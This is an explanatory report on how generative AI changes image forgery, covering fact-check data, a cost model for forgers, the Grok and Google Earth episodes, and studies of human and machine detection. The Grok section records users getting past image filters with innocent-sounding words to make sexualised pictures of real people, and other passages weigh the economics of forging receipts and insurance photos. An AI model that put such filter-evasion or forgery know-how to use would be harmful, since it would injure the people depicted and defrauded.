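*AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of pictures on the internet before generated images became common. The team, mostly from Google, trained 83 people to read English-language fact-checks and record how each false claim used pictures, video or sound. They covered 135,838 fact-checks, with data up to November 2023. The detailed findings about images come from a smaller set of about 46,600 pairings of a claim with an image.

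Miscaptioning was the most common method throughout the period with enough data to judge. One post, for example, showed a well-known hotel in Singapore and claimed it was in Kenya. In most miscaptioned images, the false description was written on the picture itself, so anyone who forwarded the picture also passed on the false description. The next most common type was an image of text that stated a false claim. Altered or fabricated pictures were the least common.

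AI-generated images made up a tiny share of the altered and fabricated pictures until early 2023, then increased quickly around the time a generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral. By the end of the study, they were nearly as common as ordinary photo edits. Some of the increase came from fact-checkers' interest in AI images. Dufour and colleagues found that the number of separate fact-checks per AI image rose sharply in early 2023, then fell back to about the level for other edited pictures.

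A newer dataset comes from X, formerly Twitter, where volunteers can write "Community Notes" that correct a post or add context to it. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected notes from January 2021 to January 2026 whose writers called a post misleading and mentioned an image or video.

| How the post misled | Images | Videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
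| Miscaptioned | 39,820 (60%) | 65,095 (76%) |
| Edited | 15,397 (23%) | 8,030 (9%) |
| AI-generated | 10,785 (16%) | 11,060 (13%) |
| Other | 133 (0.2%) | 1,946 (2%) |

Miscaptioning was the most common trick in both studies, although they used different platforms, checkers and categories. Most of the misleading images would therefore pass an examination of their pixels. Of the misleading images that were not AI-generated, 72% were miscaptioned, which is a rough guide to the proportion before AI.

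AI-generated images are becoming more common. Chrysidis and colleagues collected 1,524 AI-generated images from 2023, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520 from 2025, while the number of edited images stayed fairly steady. X introduced notes on media only during 2023, which probably explains part of the early growth. The 16% is an average over the whole period, so the 2025 share was presumably higher.

AI-generated images were on average 1.56 times as common among the 1% of posts with the most likes, reposts and replies each month as in the whole sample. That would make them roughly a quarter of the most popular misleading images.

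There are several reasons not to treat the 66,135 images as a census of false photographs:

- The researchers found them by searching the notes for words such as "photo", but also "screenshot", "graphic" and "logo", so many are not photographs.
- They counted each pairing of a note with a post, so a post with three notes could count three times.
- They could not include posts that had been deleted. The search found 112,629 notes about images, and more than 40% dropped out because the post was gone or had no image attached.
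- For about seven posts in ten, no note ever won enough agreement among raters to settle the matter. In those cases, "misleading" is only the opinion of whoever wrote the note.

The categories are also less certain than the percentages make them look. According to the supplement to *The Synthetic Media Shift*, a language model alone sorted nearly three-quarters of the entries, based mainly on the text of the note. When the team checked a sample of the images by hand, they agreed with the labels 91% to 95% of the time. But if the note's writer had not realised that an image was AI-generated, the model would probably have missed it too.

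### A range for reliability before AI

Counts of forged pictures in science and photojournalism give very different base rates (the share of pictures in a collection that are forged), mostly because the checkers applied different tests.

| What counted as a failure | Where | Share that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The journal revoked its acceptance | Microbiology manuscripts, 2023–24 | 0.2% |
| The journal retracted the paper | *Molecular and Cellular Biology* | 0.5% |
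| The paper repeated an image | Biology papers, 1995–2014 | 3.8% |
| The photographer cloned part of a picture | Contest finalists, 2015 | 12% |
| The images broke any of the journal's rules | Microbiology manuscripts, 2023–24 | 16% |
| The editing broke any of the contest's rules | Contest finalists, 2015 | 20% |
| The checkers found any problem | Animal studies of brain haemorrhage | 40% |

Between 60% and 99.8% of the items passed, depending on the test and the sample. The figures near the top of the table are the most relevant to whether a picture in an edited publication shows roughly what its caption claims. They suggest that serious failures were uncommon, perhaps one paper in a hundred or fewer outside the worst fields. The true rate must be somewhat higher, because checkers miss things and some authors only have to issue a correction. No similar count exists for newspapers, family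 albums or advertisements.

The counts don't support even a rough estimate of what share of images on the internet were misleading before AI. If 60% of misleading images are miscaptioned, the share of all images that are misleading could still be one in twenty or one in twenty thousand. Estimating it would require a random sample of everything people post. Dufour and colleagues mention a study that did this for political images on Facebook and found misinformation in a large share of them, but that result may not apply to other images, because people have more reason to mislead about politics than about personal subjects such as holidays.

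The counts can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio either, because the false claims aren't a representative sample and no one has made a matching count for true claims. In Dufour's data, about 80% of the false claims relied on an image, video or recording, far above the 1% in the invented example. Taken at face value, that share would make a picture almost worthless as evidence. But fact-checkers choose claims that are spreading, and a false claim with a striking picture is more likely to spread, so many false claims without pictures are missing from the data.

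## What generative tools change in the cost of forging a picture

The number of false claims that come with a picture depends partly on how hard the picture is to make. To forge a picture in 1950, the opponents of Senator Tydings needed suitable photographs and someone who could join them convincingly. Anyone with a phone can now make a similar picture by typing a sentence. But a forger also has to pick out the good pictures, get people to see them and avoid getting caught, and image generators help much less with that.

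### What a forger pays for

The average cost of making one picture good enough for its intended audience is

C = F/N + (g + t·w)/p

F is what the forger spends once on equipment and on learning to use it, and N is the number of forgeries that share this expense. Each attempt costs g in materials or fees. It also takes t hours of work at an hourly wage w, and for a generated picture most of that work is checking the result. The share of attempts that produce a usable picture is p. If one attempt in five succeeds, the forger needs five attempts on average for each usable picture, so the formula divides by p.

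This cost comparison adapts a model from Musser (2023), *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, which concerns propagandists who use AI to draft social media posts. Musser used wages and workloads reported at Russian propaganda outfits to estimate that a post written by a person cost about 44 cents. AI would save money if roughly a quarter of its drafts were usable, and a very reliable model could cut the cost by up to 70%. The saving was limited because somebody still had to read every draft. It is larger for pictures because checking one takes about a minute, while making one by hand can take a day.

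C leaves out distribution and the risk of exposure. With D for the cost of reaching an audience, the earlier test of whether a forgery pays becomes

gain > C + D + (chance of discovery × penalty)

Either of the added terms can be far larger than C. Musser notes that running a network of fake accounts may cost a propagandist more than writing the posts. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, a robocall used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to tell people not to vote. The recording was cheap to make, but the Federal Communications Commission fined the person responsible $6 million, as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

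### Three ways to make the same picture

Suppose a forger wants a photograph of a handshake between two politicians who have never met. The table compares the cost of a darkroom montage, an edit by a hired Photoshop artist and a generated picture, with everyone's time valued at $20 an hour.

| | Darkroom montage | Hired Photoshop edit | Generated picture, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning and equipment (F) | $5,000 | $0 | $20 |
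| Materials or fee per attempt (g) | $5 | $200 | $0.034 |
| Forger's time per attempt (t) | 8 hours | 15 minutes | 1 minute |
| Share of attempts good enough (p) | 1 in 2 | All | 1 in 10 |
| Cost of a single forgery | $5,330 | $205 | $24 |
| Cost of each of 20 forgeries | $580 | $205 | $5 |

Only two of these prices have a documented basis. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of 39 deceptive pieces of AI content from the 2024 elections could have been produced without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars, for example by hiring Photoshop experts or voice actors. The $200 fee is an illustrative figure within that range. Google's *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash* gives $0.034 as the price of a picture about 1,000 pixels across, delivered in four seconds. Everything else in the table is invented, including all the darkroom figures.

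OpenAI charges by the token, a small unit of data. Its *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* lists a price of $30 per million tokens of image output, so a picture that used 1,000 tokens would cost three cents. Many users pay nothing. When an earlier OpenAI image model came out, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported that free accounts got better lettering and sharper editing. But most of the improvement came from a mode that reasons about the request and can search the web. That mode required a plan costing at least $20 a month.

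The weakest guess in the table is that one generated picture in ten is good enough, but the comparison with a hired editor doesn't depend much on it. Even if only one in 500 were good enough, a usable picture would cost about $184, though the forger would spend more than eight hours looking at failures.

Without the hour of learning, a generated picture in this example costs $3.67, about nine-tenths of which is the forger's time. If Google charged nothing, the forger would save 34 cents. If half the attempts succeeded instead of a tenth, the cost would fall to 73 cents. Better models therefore help a forger more than cheaper ones do, at least where labour is expensive. One Russian outfit in Musser's data offered workers roughly $2 an hour in 2022. At that wage the picture would cost 67 cents, split about equally between Google's fee and labour.

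The success rate also depends on the audience. A picture that convinces people scrolling on a phone may fail as soon as an examiner opens the file, so fooling the phone users can take much less time and money than fooling the examiner.

An editor hired to forge a picture might also refuse, talk about the job or keep the emails, which are risks the table doesn't include. Someone who uses an image generator needs no accomplice, although the company that runs it may keep a record of the request.

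### Lies that used to cost too much

Generative AI mainly saves time for governments, political campaigns and newspapers, which could always afford forgery. Stalin's publishers kept retouchers on staff, and the *Evening Graphic* employed artists to paste heads onto bodies. Someone forging a picture that might swing a Senate election will hardly care whether it costs $5 or $5,000.

Cheaper forgery makes much more difference to small lies. Suppose an employee could gain $40 from a fake restaurant receipt. Paying an editor $205 to make one would lose money, but a $5 forgery would leave a gain of $35. If the employee has a 1% chance of being caught and losing a job worth $3,000 to them, the expected loss is $30, so the forgery is still slightly worthwhile. If the employer raises that chance to 2%, the expected loss is $60 and the forgery isn't worth the risk. So even fairly light checking could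 undo much of the effect of cheap forgery, provided the person has something to lose.

Damage claims work similarly. A claimant who adds a second dent to a photograph of a car might gain $300. Paying an editor $205 would leave them with $95 and a witness to the fraud. With a generator, they would keep nearly all of the $300 and could do the same again next year.

Harassment usually brings no money, so the gain has to be measured by how much trouble and expense the harasser is willing to accept. A teenager with a passing grudge against a classmate probably wouldn't pay $200 for a humiliating picture, or explain to a stranger what it should show, but typing a sentence into a generative tool is much easier.

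In this example, the tools mainly add forgeries worth about $5 to $200. People had little reason to doubt pictures of receipts and dented bumpers, because hardly anyone would have bothered to forge them.

### How much less a picture proves

In the earlier example, a matching picture existed for 50% of true claims and 1% of false ones. Suppose cheap forgery raises the second figure to 10%, and nothing else changes. The likelihood ratio falls from 50 to

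50% ÷ 10% = 5

If a claim is as likely to be true as false, seeing a picture of it now raises its probability to 83%, compared with 98% before generative AI. Out of 1,000 such claims, 250 of the 500 true ones and 50 of the 500 false ones now have a picture, so one pictured claim in six is false, compared with one in 51 before.

To return to 98%, the viewer needs another piece of evidence with a ratio of 10, such as a reliable witness. For an outlandish claim that starts at one chance in a thousand, the picture now raises the probability to only about 0.5%, instead of just under 5%. A missing picture also becomes slightly weaker evidence against a claim, because more false claims now come with a picture.

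For comparison, *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) proposes that courts require a ratio of at least 10 before admitting a recording as authentic. The comparison is loose because that ratio concerns where the file came from, not whether a claim about the world is true.

Nobody has measured the real change, and it will differ between kinds of claim. Where a lie was always worth spending a few hundred dollars on a forgery, the share of false claims that come with a picture may have hardly changed. The drop to 83% is more plausible for small insurance claims, expenses and gossip about private people, where the cost used to deter most forgers.

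Some true claims also come with forged pictures. Early in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian media circulated fake satellite images of damage to an American base in Bahrain. According to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026), real satellite images later showed that the base had been damaged, but not in the way the fakes depicted.

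### What current models add

Early image generators often garbled lettering, which made them poor tools for forging paperwork. Google now promises legible text even from its Lite model, and Wu and colleagues list several other models that can handle whole page layouts or more than one language. Forgers can use such models to make receipts, invoices, payment screenshots and official notices. In April 2026 Chinese news outlets examined a false poster announcing an executive's appointment and a forged statement that a company had dissolved. Reporters also asked a chatbot to change the portraits, names and dates on pictures of identity documents. Wu and colleagues caution that such tests don't establish how reliably the method works or how often people use it.

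Models have also become better at showing the same person in several pictures. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to 14 reference images and can keep five people consistent. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes a similar improvement, with people from a user's photographs staying recognisable in new settings.

A forger can therefore show one invented meeting from several angles. This weakens checks like the one that two matching videos of Corey Lewandowski provided in 2016. If two unconnected bystanders each take a photograph, their likelihood ratios multiply, so two pictures with a ratio of 5 each have a combined ratio of 25. But if one forger made both, the second picture took almost no extra work and adds almost no evidence. Viewers can't tell whether the pictures came from different people by comparing them, so they have to find out another way.

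Some models can search the web before or while they make a picture. This lets them include a real street sign or company logo in a picture of an event that never happened. A viewer who checks the background against a map will find that it matches, and may wrongly conclude that the event happened.

Editing by conversation has also become more reliable. OpenAI says that Images 2.5 keeps earlier changes in place over several rounds of editing without making the picture worse. This raises p in the formula, because the forger can repair a failed attempt instead of throwing it away. Conversational editing also makes it easy to alter real photographs. A claimant can start with a genuine picture of the car and ask for a dent, and the number plate, driveway and weather will already be correct.

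OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people were making 4 billion pictures a week with the company's tools by November 2026, up from 3 billion in September. The fastest setting took as little as six seconds. Most of these pictures are presumably harmless, and the total doesn't measure how many people use them to deceive.

### Models outside company control

A company that runs an image generator can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts. It can't do this to people who download a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and run it on their own computers. Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, which can be downloaded this way, accepts up to ten reference images and can edit selected areas of a picture. Its users pay for hardware and electricity instead of a fee for each picture, which raises F and brings g close to zero.

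Licences and laws still apply to people who run downloaded models, but nobody checks their requests. Musser found that monitoring by AI companies does little to raise a propagandist's costs if a downloadable model is available, because blocked users can switch to it. The same reasoning applies to pictures, but setting up a model at home takes some skill and a suitable computer. Company controls can therefore still stop people who act on impulse, probably including many harassers and small-time cheats.

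### Sexualised pictures made with Grok

The best-documented misuse of AI image editing happened on X. On 23 and 24 December 2025, the AI company xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the platform, including pictures other people had posted. Clicking it opened xAI's chatbot, Grok. Users could also send a public request to the @Grok account, which posted the edited picture in the same thread. Within days, people were using Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Some got round the filters with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss".

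The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), published in June, concluded that X Corp. and X.AI had broken Canadian privacy law because they had no valid consent from the people in the pictures. The Commissioner also criticised the companies for responding too slowly, since they learned of the problem on 28 December but took more than ten days to introduce their main technical restrictions. Both companies disputed the findings. The Commissioner did not consider the matter resolved because they had not yet shown that their new safeguards worked.

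Nobody knows how many pictures there were. News reports estimated 1.8 million sexualised images from 29 December onwards. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million by 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The Commissioner endorsed neither figure. X said it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, but that count excludes unreported posts.

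Hiring people to make even the lower estimate of 1.8 million edits would have cost about $370 million at the old price of $205 each, and many editors would have had to agree to do the work.

On 8 January xAI blocked requests to @Grok for sexualised pictures of real people and restricted the account's image generation to paying subscribers. It extended the block to its other Grok services on 14 January. AI Forensics, a nonprofit, had found that more than half of a sample of Grok's images from around New Year showed people in minimal clothing. On 13 and 14 January the share was close to 10%. The drop is consistent with small obstacles deterring many people, but xAI changed the price and the filters on the same day, so the effect of each is unclear. The samples may also have included pictures of invented people, or of people who had consented.

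Many of these pictures probably deceived nobody, because @Grok posted them in reply to public requests. They are better evidence of how many people will make an abusive picture when making one is nearly free than of how many viewers will believe one. But a copy sent to the victim's employer without the original thread could still deceive.

### Satellite images on request

On 30 July 2026 Google added an image generator to Google Earth, its collection of satellite and aerial pictures. In *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, the product manager suggested showing pupils how Pompeii looked before the eruption, or showing clients what an empty lot in Tokyo might become (Horowitz, 2026). Users only had to zoom in on a place and type what they wanted to see there.

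The open-source researcher Henk van Ess asked Google Earth's AI image editor for pictures of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bombed hospital in Gaza, and it blocked none of the requests. NPR used the tool to make pictures of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and the US Capitol complex under water. A reporter from 404 Media made a picture of a blast crater in Los Angeles, according to Engadget's *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools it added to Google Earth* (2026). Google withdrew the tool the next day, saying that people had shared screenshots that appeared to break its rules. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) quotes the company's defence that other Google Earth users could not see the generated pictures and that all of them carried a watermark.

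The best-known pictures came from people testing the tool, so the episode is weak evidence of actual deception. It is better evidence that investigators may later be unable to rely on satellite images, which they have used to check photographs taken on the ground. Jake Godin of Bellingcat, a group that investigates events from public pictures and data, told NPR that satellite images had been "kind of a safe bet" because they were hard to fake. Few organisations own satellites, and few people knew how to imitate a view from hundreds of miles up.

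People could already fake satellite images before Google released its tool. The false pictures of the Bahrain base had appeared months earlier, and seem to have combined Google Earth images with Google's AI. The new tool combined those steps into one, and Godin expected that convenience to make fakes more common. Withdrawing the tool made faking less convenient again, but anyone could still take a screenshot of a satellite image and upload it to another generator.

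### Fraud that nobody has counted properly

Small frauds should show the effect of cheap forgery most clearly, but the data are poor. Entrust, a company that sells identity checks, reported that digital forgeries made up 57% of the document fraud it detected in the year to August 2024. Wu and colleagues point out that this figure covers one company's customers and does not separate generative AI from ordinary editing software. It is also a share of the fraud that Entrust caught, so it doesn't show how many documents were false. The data end well before the current models came out.

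Several insurers say the problem is growing, and they have less obvious reason to exaggerate it than detection companies do. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *Aviva stops 'record levels of claims fraud' as AI is abused* that Aviva stopped record levels of claims fraud in 2025 and that fraudsters increasingly used AI-generated images and documents. Two insurance lawyers, France and Budworth (2026), argue in *How AI is making insurance fraud harder to detect* that AI has made organised fraud faster, cheaper and more sophisticated. Australian insurers say their defences have not kept pace with doctored photographs and invented paperwork, according to *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (Insurance Business, 2026).

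These accounts are consistent with what the cost formula predicts, but they don't measure the change. Aviva's record covers claims fraud in general, and an insurer can also set a record by catching more fraud, even if the amount committed stays the same. To measure the change, an insurer would need to investigate a random sample of the claims it had already paid, much as Bik's team checked papers that nobody had complained about.

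Cheap forgery can also hurt honest claimants if insurers respond by doubting every photograph. Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at the claims firm Woodgate & Clark, worries that people are dismissing genuine footage as AI (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*).

### Whether production was ever the obstacle

Some researchers think the focus on production cost is misplaced, at least in politics. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, argue that false content was already plentiful online and easy to produce, yet most people saw little of it. A small group of very active users consumed most of it because it suited what they already believed. Producing more false content doesn't increase demand for it, and the new content has to compete for the same limited attention. They also expect better-looking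 fakes to make little difference, since people had long been able to make realistic ones with Photoshop.

Kapoor and Narayanan tested a similar argument on a list of 78 uses of AI in elections held in 2024. Half involved no intent to deceive, such as a candidate with laryngitis who openly used a copy of his own voice. The deceptive half would have been cheap to reproduce without AI. For instance, Donald Trump shared generated pictures of Taylor Swift fans in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, but he could have got much the same result by handing out shirts at a rally. Two of the pictures he shared were real photographs of a supporter. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which false election content made without AI was seven times as common as AI-generated content.

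The list included only known cases, so it would have missed any forgery good enough to escape notice. But *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using evidence on political advertising. Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertisements during the 2024 US presidential election, although research finds that political advertising has very small effects. An analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. If professionals with that much money can barely change how people vote, a forged photograph is unlikely to do much better.

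This argument is strong on votes but weaker on whether people can trust photographs. Simon and Altay themselves note that fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs but hardly change how people intend to vote. A forgery could likewise convince people that an event took place without changing their votes. An election study would then find no effect, even though the picture had misled people.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports part of the sceptics' case. Miscaptioned pictures, which take almost no effort to make with or without AI, still outnumbered generated ones in the Community Notes data. But generated images grew more common each year and were overrepresented among the most popular misleading posts, so at least some of them reached a wide audience. Wu and colleagues describe a generated photograph of Donald Trump kissing an aide, which went viral in September 2026. The popularity of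 these pictures does not prove that people believed them, and many may have shared them as jokes.

Cost, quality and distribution may all matter less than both the sceptics and their opponents assume. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and other creators often limited their legal and reputational risks by making their use of AI obvious, or by using it to promote someone instead of attacking an opponent. It also found that whether a picture caught on depended heavily on its social context. These findings apply to people with reputations and careers to protect, who face the same penalties for forgery as before, but less well to anonymous accounts.

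The sceptics also limited their claims in ways that people who cite them can miss. Simon, Altay and Mercier relied mostly on evidence from rich democracies, and mentioned non-consensual pornography, identity theft and scams as separate problems. Kapoor and Narayanan's list contained four financial scams, which they called a different problem with different dynamics. Their "few hundred dollars" is trivial for a presidential campaign but far too much for someone forging a $40 receipt.

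Demand and distribution limit forgers much less outside politics. An insurance fraudster only has to convince one claims handler, whose job is to review whatever customers send in. A harasser may need to reach only a victim's classmates, who already share a group chat. On X, the @Grok account distributed the pictures it generated by posting them in threads that people were already reading.

The same distinction affects how far the likelihood ratio falls for a particular viewer. On a news feed, most forgeries disappear without anyone sharing them, and a reader who follows careful outlets will see few of the rest. A claims handler receives every forged picture that a customer submits, so if false claims with pictures become ten times as common, as in the revised example, the handler sees the full increase.

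## How well people and software can spot forged pictures

Cheap forgery would matter much less if the claims handler or a program could recognise forged pictures. In most tests, people do better than they would by guessing, but not reliably enough to settle a dispute. Software can do very well on the kinds of pictures its developers trained it on, but much worse on others.

### Photographs edited by hand

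Nightingale, Wade and Watson ran two online experiments for *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (2017). In the first, 707 people each judged whether ten photographs of everyday scenes had been altered. Nightingale had altered five of them, each in a different way. In one she whitened teeth or removed wrinkles, in the second she added or removed an object, in the third she bent part of the scene, in the fourth she made a shadow fall the wrong way, and in the fifth she did all four. Participants could take as long as they liked.

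Participants classified 66% of the pictures correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 72% of the originals and 60% of the altered pictures, even though they knew to look for alterations. Anyone who called a picture altered then had to choose the altered part from a grid of nine boxes. Participants located 45% of the alterations. Random clicks would have located 24%, because the average alteration covered about two boxes.

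The originals in the first experiment came from the internet, so somebody might already have edited them. For the second experiment, Nightingale took the photographs herself. A new group of 659 people classified 62% of the pictures correctly (58% of the originals and 65% of the altered ones). Everyone now had to choose which of 12 boxes contained an alteration, even after calling a picture genuine, and they located 56% of the alterations. Random clicks would have located 17%, or 23% after allowing for the boxes people prefer when they guess. For 18% of the altered pictures, people correctly said that something was wrong but pointed to the wrong place.

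In the second experiment, people were more likely to spot an edit the more it changed the colour and brightness of the pixels (a correlation of 0.80). They caught about 80% of the pictures with added or removed objects but only 40% of the airbrushed ones. This favours a forger who needs only a small change, such as a different date on a receipt. Whether the edited scene was physically possible mattered less. Impossible scenes were easier to spot than plausible ones in the first experiment but harder in the second.

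Farid and Bravo found in 2010 that people are bad at using physical clues. They drew simple shapes on a computer and gave some scenes inconsistent shadows, reflections or perspective. People almost always noticed when shadows ran in opposite directions, but they did only slightly better than chance when the shadows came from two lamps on the same side of the room. Nightingale and her co-authors suggest that the visual system accepts a shadow as long as it is roughly right. Nightingale, Wade and colleagues later concluded in *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (2019) that people don't readily use these clues, though they might if taught how.

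### Generated faces

The best-known test of generated pictures used faces from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, an older kind of image generator. One part of a GAN makes a face and keeps adjusting it until another part can no longer distinguish it from real ones. In *How realistic are AI-generated faces?*, Farid describes a study, published in 2022, in which he and Nightingale showed 315 people 128 faces each, half of them real. On average, people classified 48.2% of the faces correctly, slightly worse than guessing. In the same research, people also rated the generated faces as more trustworthy than the real ones.

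GANs were unusually good at one narrow subject, a face looking at the camera against a mostly empty background. Later generators can make almost any scene, but for a while their faces may have been easier to recognise as fake than GAN faces. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, people judged real faces to be real more often than they did faces from newer, diffusion-based generators, whereas this had not been true of GAN faces.

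Recent tests of portraits disagree. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people tested between August 2025 and January 2026 scored 85.2% on average with real photographs and portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. But in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people averaged only 54% with real pictures and ones from the image generator Midjourney. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) reported that people could not distinguish generated pictures of familiar faces from photographs.

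Much of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of pictures, because Pavão deliberately collected difficult ones. The viewers differ too. Among Kim and Kim's participants who used phones, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65. Among those who used computers, it fell by about 9 points over the same range. The ChatGPT portraits were harder than the Imagen ones. Participants who looked for odd textures or a painting-like appearance did slightly better, though both clues could disappear with the next model.

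### Larger tests with more kinds of pictures

Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed an online game that Microsoft had built. In one week of August 2024, some 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements, and 62% were correct, which Roca and colleagues describe as only slightly better than a coin flip. Players recognised roughly 63% of the generated pictures and 59% of the real ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. The overall score obscures this ability because two-thirds of the pictures were generated, and a player who called everything fake would have scored about 68% despite rejecting every real photograph.

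The three pictures that fooled players most often were real photographs from the US national archives. Fewer than one player in five judged each of them correctly. The hardest shows American troops near a helicopter in Afghanistan, in strange light, with the rotor blades frozen by a fast shutter. Only 12.6% of judgements of it were right. Players were also right less than half the time about real photographs in which AI had replaced a single object. The same technique can be used to add a dent to a real picture of a car.

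*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 749,828 judgements from 50,444 people. They correctly identified 76% of the generated pictures and 74% of the real ones. The team made more than 3,000 pictures, mostly of people, with 2024 generators and kept 450 that didn't look fake at first glance. Even these often had faults such as misshapen hands, plastic-looking skin or shadows that matched nothing in the scene.

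Kamali and colleagues found that people's accuracy depended partly on how complicated the scene was, how long they could look at it, and whether a person had selected the generated pictures. A forger who makes ten pictures and keeps the best one is selecting in a similar way, so tests of unselected pictures probably make forgery look easier to spot than it is.

### Receipts, dents and broken screens

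Portraits are a poor substitute for the pictures that insurers and small-claims courts receive. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of this latter kind, including damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. They had GPT-4o describe each photograph, then gave the description to six image generators, which made 1,200 matching fakes. Each of 136 people without forensic training judged 20 pictures, half of them real. Four general-purpose AI models that accept images judged the whole set.

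The people got 64.8% right overall, but that average conceals large differences between generators.

| Generator | Fakes that people recognised | Fakes that the four AI models recognised, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93% | 98% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83% | 86% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62% | 40% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 53% | 15% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51% | 20% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 49% | 6% |

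People also called 36% of the real photographs fake. A likelihood ratio puts the two rates together. If someone says a picture is fake, and the only likely forger would have used Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the ratio is

49% ÷ 36% ≈ 1.4

If the picture was as likely to be fake as real beforehand, that opinion raises the probability that it is fake only from 50% to about 58%, so it is of little use.

The AI models made a different kind of mistake. In 800 judgements of real photographs, they never classified one as fake, so a verdict of "fake" is strong evidence that a picture is fake. But they also classified 94% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image as real, so a verdict of "real" is almost no evidence that a picture is real. Its likelihood ratio is only 100 ÷ 94, or about 1.06, in favour of the picture being real.

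Human judges did worst on real receipts, judging 51% of them fake. They also missed 29% of the fake receipts. Since most receipts are presumably genuine, an employer who relied on staff to spot fakes by eye could accuse more honest employees than dishonest ones.

The experiment made forgeries easier to spot than they would be in a real dispute in one way, and harder in another. Tan and colleagues kept the first picture each generator produced, while a forger would choose among several. But participants couldn't zoom in, ask for another photograph or look at the car.

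### Radiologists before and after a warning

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers tell people to look for fakes, but a claims handler or doctor has no particular reason to do so with an ordinary file. Mickael Tordjman and colleagues tested what happens without a warning, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). They recruited 17 radiologists from six countries and used 264 X-rays, half of them generated.

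The radiologists first graded the technical quality of X-rays of various body parts without knowing the study's real purpose. ChatGPT had generated some of the X-rays. When the researchers then asked whether anything seemed unusual, only 41% of the radiologists (apparently seven of the 17) identified AI-generated images.

Once radiologists knew that some of the X-rays were fake, they classified 75% correctly on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. On a second set, which mixed real chest X-rays with ones made by RoentGen, a specialised medical image generator, they scored between 62% and 78%. Years of experience made no difference, although specialists in bones and muscles did better than other radiologists. The generated pictures tended to look too perfect, with very smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and suspiciously clean fractures.

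### Whether training helps

Training and feedback help people spot fake faces, at least during an experiment. Farid and Nightingale gave 219 new participants a short lesson on the flaws in GAN faces and told them after each answer whether it was right. These participants averaged 59.0% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for people who had no help.

This doesn't establish whether the lesson or the feedback made the difference. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) separated the two in *Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media*. They asked 268 people to classify 32 pictures from an online community that edits photographs for fun. People without help got 18.0 right on average, people who received feedback got 22.1, and people who also received short lessons got 22.3. The difference between the last two groups was too small to show that the lessons had an effect.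 Feedback helped within the first four pictures, but nobody tested the participants again later.

In a much bigger study, instruction alone improved performance only marginally. Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2022), in *Investigating age-related differences in ability to distinguish between original and manipulated images*, showed about half of 15,873 people a 66-second video on the kinds of edits they were about to see. Older people did worse than younger ones and were more likely to say they had checked the shadows and lighting, a strategy that wasn't associated with better results. Many participants were also more confident than their scores justified.

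Practice without feedback doesn't seem to help either, since Tan's participants were no better on their last five pictures than on their first five. People usually get no feedback in everyday life, where someone who believes a fake online may never find out. An insurance company could do better by training its staff on old claims whose outcome it knows, but it would have to keep replacing the examples as clues go out of date. Farid's best clues to GAN faces were mismatched earrings and eyes that always sat in the same place in the frame, and neither helps much against a generator that can put a face anywhere.

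Slower answers tend to be less accurate. In Tan's experiment, 72% of the fastest fifth of answers were correct, compared with 61% of the slowest fifth. Slower answers were also less accurate in the study by Hoq and colleagues, and in Nightingale's 2017 experiments when the picture had been altered. The most likely reason is that people spend more time on pictures they can't work out.

### Traces left by cameras and editing

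Forensic examiners look for traces that people can't see. One of the most useful is a fixed pattern in the camera's sensor, because no two pixels respond to light in exactly the same way. Roughly,

recorded brightness = light × (1 + k) + random noise

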